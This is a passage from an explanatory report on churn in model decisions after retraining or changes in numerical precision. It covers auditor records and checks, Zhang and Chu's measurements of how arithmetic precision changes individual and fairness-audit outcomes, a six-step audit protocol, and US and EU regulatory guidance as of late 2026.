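A statistician who knew that 0.2 was a standard deviation could try to estimate churn from it. If flips are independent, churn is 2n times the variance of accuracy, which gives 8% for 10,000 patients. However, 0.2 could be rounded from a value between 0.15 and 0.25, so churn could be from 4.5% to 12.5%, or 450 to 1,250 patients. That range could also be wrong if flips tend to happen together.

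The line also doesn't show who is affected. It leaves out the 530 patients with close to an even chance of either decision, the higher churn among older patients and the 50 places on the call list that go to different patients. Another hospital could truthfully publish the same line even if retraining replaced only 11 of the 200 patients on its list, because its highest scores were further apart.

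### Records an auditor should ask for

An auditor who has only the report cannot tell whether the hospital left out inconvenient runs. Checking that takes the underlying records:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Log of every run, with its seed, settings and start time | Whether the team left out failed or rejected runs |
| Data version used in each run | Whether the runs differ only in the way the report describes |
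| Unrounded scores, by patient and run | Churn, flip rates and overlap, at any threshold or list length |
| Saved copies of the old and new models | Whether they still produce the recorded scores |
| Software versions, hardware and number format | Whether the tests match the system in use |
| Call lists, with any changes by nurses | Whether the scores determined who got a call |
| Dated rule for choosing the final model | Whether the team chose it after seeing the results |

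The log should include settings that the team left at their defaults. Riley and Collins trained a random forest on heart-attack patients, and its predictions differed from those of the bootstrap versions by an average of 4.7 percentage points with the software's default settings and 1.9 points with shallower trees.

File names are weak evidence of which data or model a team used, because someone can change a file and keep its name. A hash is more reliable because it is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, checked the hashes of their models and input data before every run.

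A developer choosing among equally accurate models can pick the one that looks best, so they should declare the selection rule beforehand. The rule can include stability. Miller and Blume, for example, recommend making the reliability of individual predictions a primary criterion when models are similarly accurate. If the hospital's log has seeds 1 to 102 but no seed 37, the auditor should ask what happened to that run. The accuracy of the model in use may also suggest that the developer picked the best of many runs. About one run in ten would reach 90.2% by luck, whereas 90.4% is typical of the best of 100.

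### Checks to repeat

The auditor can do most of the checks without training a model. When the auditor reruns the saved model on a sample of patients, the scores should match the original ones. The churn, flip rates and list overlap calculated from the score table should match those in the report.

An auditor can check the hospital's 100 training runs with two new ones. The auditor chooses the seeds and bootstrap samples, then watches the hospital train the models. If flips are independent and the hospital's figure of 5% average churn is correct, the two models should disagree on about 465 to 535 of the 10,000 patients. If they disagree on 700, either the hospital's figure is wrong or the original runs differed in some way from the new ones.

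If the hospital refuses to retrain the model, or the model belongs to a supplier, the auditor can score the same patients with each past version. Comparing the results shows how many decisions past updates changed, but it cannot separate the effect of chance from that of new data and changes to the pipeline.

A single set of scores can also give an upper limit on churn. Zhang and Chu point out that a decision can change only if its score moves far enough to reach the threshold. The hospital has about 125 patients per point of score on either side of its threshold, so if no score moves by more than 10 points, at most about 2,500 decisions can change. The auditor has to get the largest movement from another source, such as past versions of the model.

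### One model, several ways of computing it

Even rerunning the same saved model can change decisions, because computers round numbers. Strict 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. Many chips can work faster by keeping only two or three, and some software does this by default.

Zhang and Chu measured the effect by changing how the computer calculated the scores while keeping the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. The table shows how many of 204,204 decisions by a language model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) differed from those made with 64-bit arithmetic. vLLM is a program for running language models.

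| Set-up, on the same type of chip | Decisions changed | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42 |
| TF32 (rounds inputs to about three digits) | 41 | $10 |
| BF16 (two to three digits) | 586 | $6 |
| BF16 with vLLM | 448 | $13 |
| FP8 (8-bit numbers) with vLLM | 3,654 | $12 |

Strict 32-bit arithmetic also changed nothing on two other types of chip. At $42 per million decisions, scoring 10,000 patients this way would cost about 42 cents, so cost is no reason for a hospital to skip the check with a model of this size.

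The people affected varied with the chip. TF32 changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, but only about 22 decisions changed on both. Most of the evidence that the two sets overlapped by more than chance came from the mortgage data.

On the readmission data, FP8 changed 822 of 19,938 decisions at a fixed threshold. When each set-up flagged its own top 10%, FP8 still replaced 232 of the roughly 2,000 hospital stays on the list. The model ranked stays barely better than chance on this task (AUC 0.55), so these numbers are not evidence that patients would receive worse care.

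### A fairness verdict that changed

Zhang and Chu also used a 24-billion-parameter model to predict whether people in 20,000 census records were employed. It classified 45% as employed with strict 32-bit arithmetic and 54% with FP8 and vLLM. They tested whether two gaps between men and women were within 5 percentage points. The demographic-parity gap is the difference in the share classified as employed. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of that difference among people who have jobs and that difference among people who do not.

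| | Strict 32-bit | FP8 with vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic-parity gap (points) | 5.7 (fail) | 4.2 (pass) |
| Equalized-odds gap (points) | 5.2 (fail) | 3.9 (pass) |

The paper does not conclude that FP8 is fairer. When both set-ups had to select the same number of people, FP8 failed the demographic-parity test with a gap of 5.4 points. It still passed the equalized-odds test, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. With survey weights, which make the sample represent California's population, the 32-bit version already passed the equalized-odds test.

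The original verdict was also uncertain. The 95% sampling interval for the 32-bit demographic-parity gap was 4.3 to 7.0 points, so another sample of people could have produced a pass with the same arithmetic. The two set-ups also differed in more than rounding. Switching to vLLM at BF16 was enough to pass the equalized-odds test, and switching from BF16 to FP8 within vLLM then brought the demographic-parity gap below the limit.

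The researchers chose the 5-point limit themselves. No set-up changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Changing only the arithmetic did not alter any of the planned fairness verdicts. In an additional check with survey weights, TF32 moved one gap from 4.999 points to just over the limit, at 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on another. Zhang and Chu therefore conclude that ordinary changes in precision do not routinely reverse audits.

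Retraining a small neural network with a new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions, depending on the dataset. Changing only the arithmetic altered at most 31 decisions on any dataset, or about 0.04%. An auditor who finds that a model gives the same answers on two machines has therefore learned very little about how its decisions will change at the next retraining.

### Zhang and Chu's audit protocol

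Zhang and Chu propose that audits record the computing set-up in six steps:

1. Before scoring, the auditor declares which set-ups to test, including the one in use and a strict 32-bit control, along with the groups, weights and tests.
2. The auditor checks that each set-up really uses the declared arithmetic.
3. The auditor scores every record at least twice under each set-up.
4. The auditor counts changed decisions and finds the lowest and highest value of each fairness measure.
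5. If every run gives the same verdict, the auditor records it as numerically robust. Otherwise, the auditor records that it depends on the set-up.
6. For a verdict that depends on the set-up, the auditor either audits the set-up in use or requires tighter arithmetic, and reports which.

The range in step 4 is separate from the sampling interval. For the 24-billion-parameter model, the demographic-parity gap was 5.67 to 5.68 points across strict 32-bit and TF32, so the model failed under both, although a new sample might have produced a pass. Across all five set-ups, the gap ranged from 4.17 to 5.68 points, so whether the model passed depended on the set-up.

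The auditor chooses the set-ups because a developer could otherwise pick one that passes. Any later change to the software, chip or driver reopens the audit until rescoring gives the same decisions and verdicts. This is hard to apply to a model that a supplier runs on its own servers, since an outsider cannot verify the arithmetic. Zhang and Chu would mark such a set-up as unverified. They acknowledge that their own records are incomplete by this standard because the records omit the versions of some low-level software.

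The hospital could report its fairness results similarly, with its 100 training runs in place of the set-ups. It should give the middle 95% of the results as well as the extremes, because the full range tends to widen as runs are added.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for in late 2026

None of the US or EU documents below explicitly obliges an organisation to report churn, flip rates or other case-level stability figures.

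TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting clinical prediction studies, and it creates no legal duty to publish these figures. Researchers can add a stability table to their paper whether or not the checklist asks for one. Riley and Collins recommend that researchers always examine instability when developing a clinical model, and suggest that reviewers consider the results when rating a study's risk of bias.

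SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main document for US banks until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other regulators issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, and one of them, the OCC (2026), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It describes good practice in testing, comparing predictions with outcomes, monitoring and documentation, but does not call for case-level stability figures. Banks will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

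The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to AI medical devices in the United States. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan covers how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce the changes, and what effect they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

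The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as non-binding, so it does not require manufacturers to report churn. But a plan includes performance requirements for the changes it covers, and a manufacturer could include a limit on churn or losses among them. Zhang and Chu note that the guidance counts new hardware as a change but does not mention numerical precision.

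*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. A model that stays 90% accurate while changing 5% of its decisions at every update could arguably meet the consistency duty, which concerns accuracy and not individual answers. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". This might support a stricter reading, but it sets no measure or limit for churn.

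*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually clarify what consistency means. The European Commission's *Recital 74* also links the duties to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so regulators might expect stability checks if they became standard practice.

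These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and routinely retraining an unchanged pipeline might not count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
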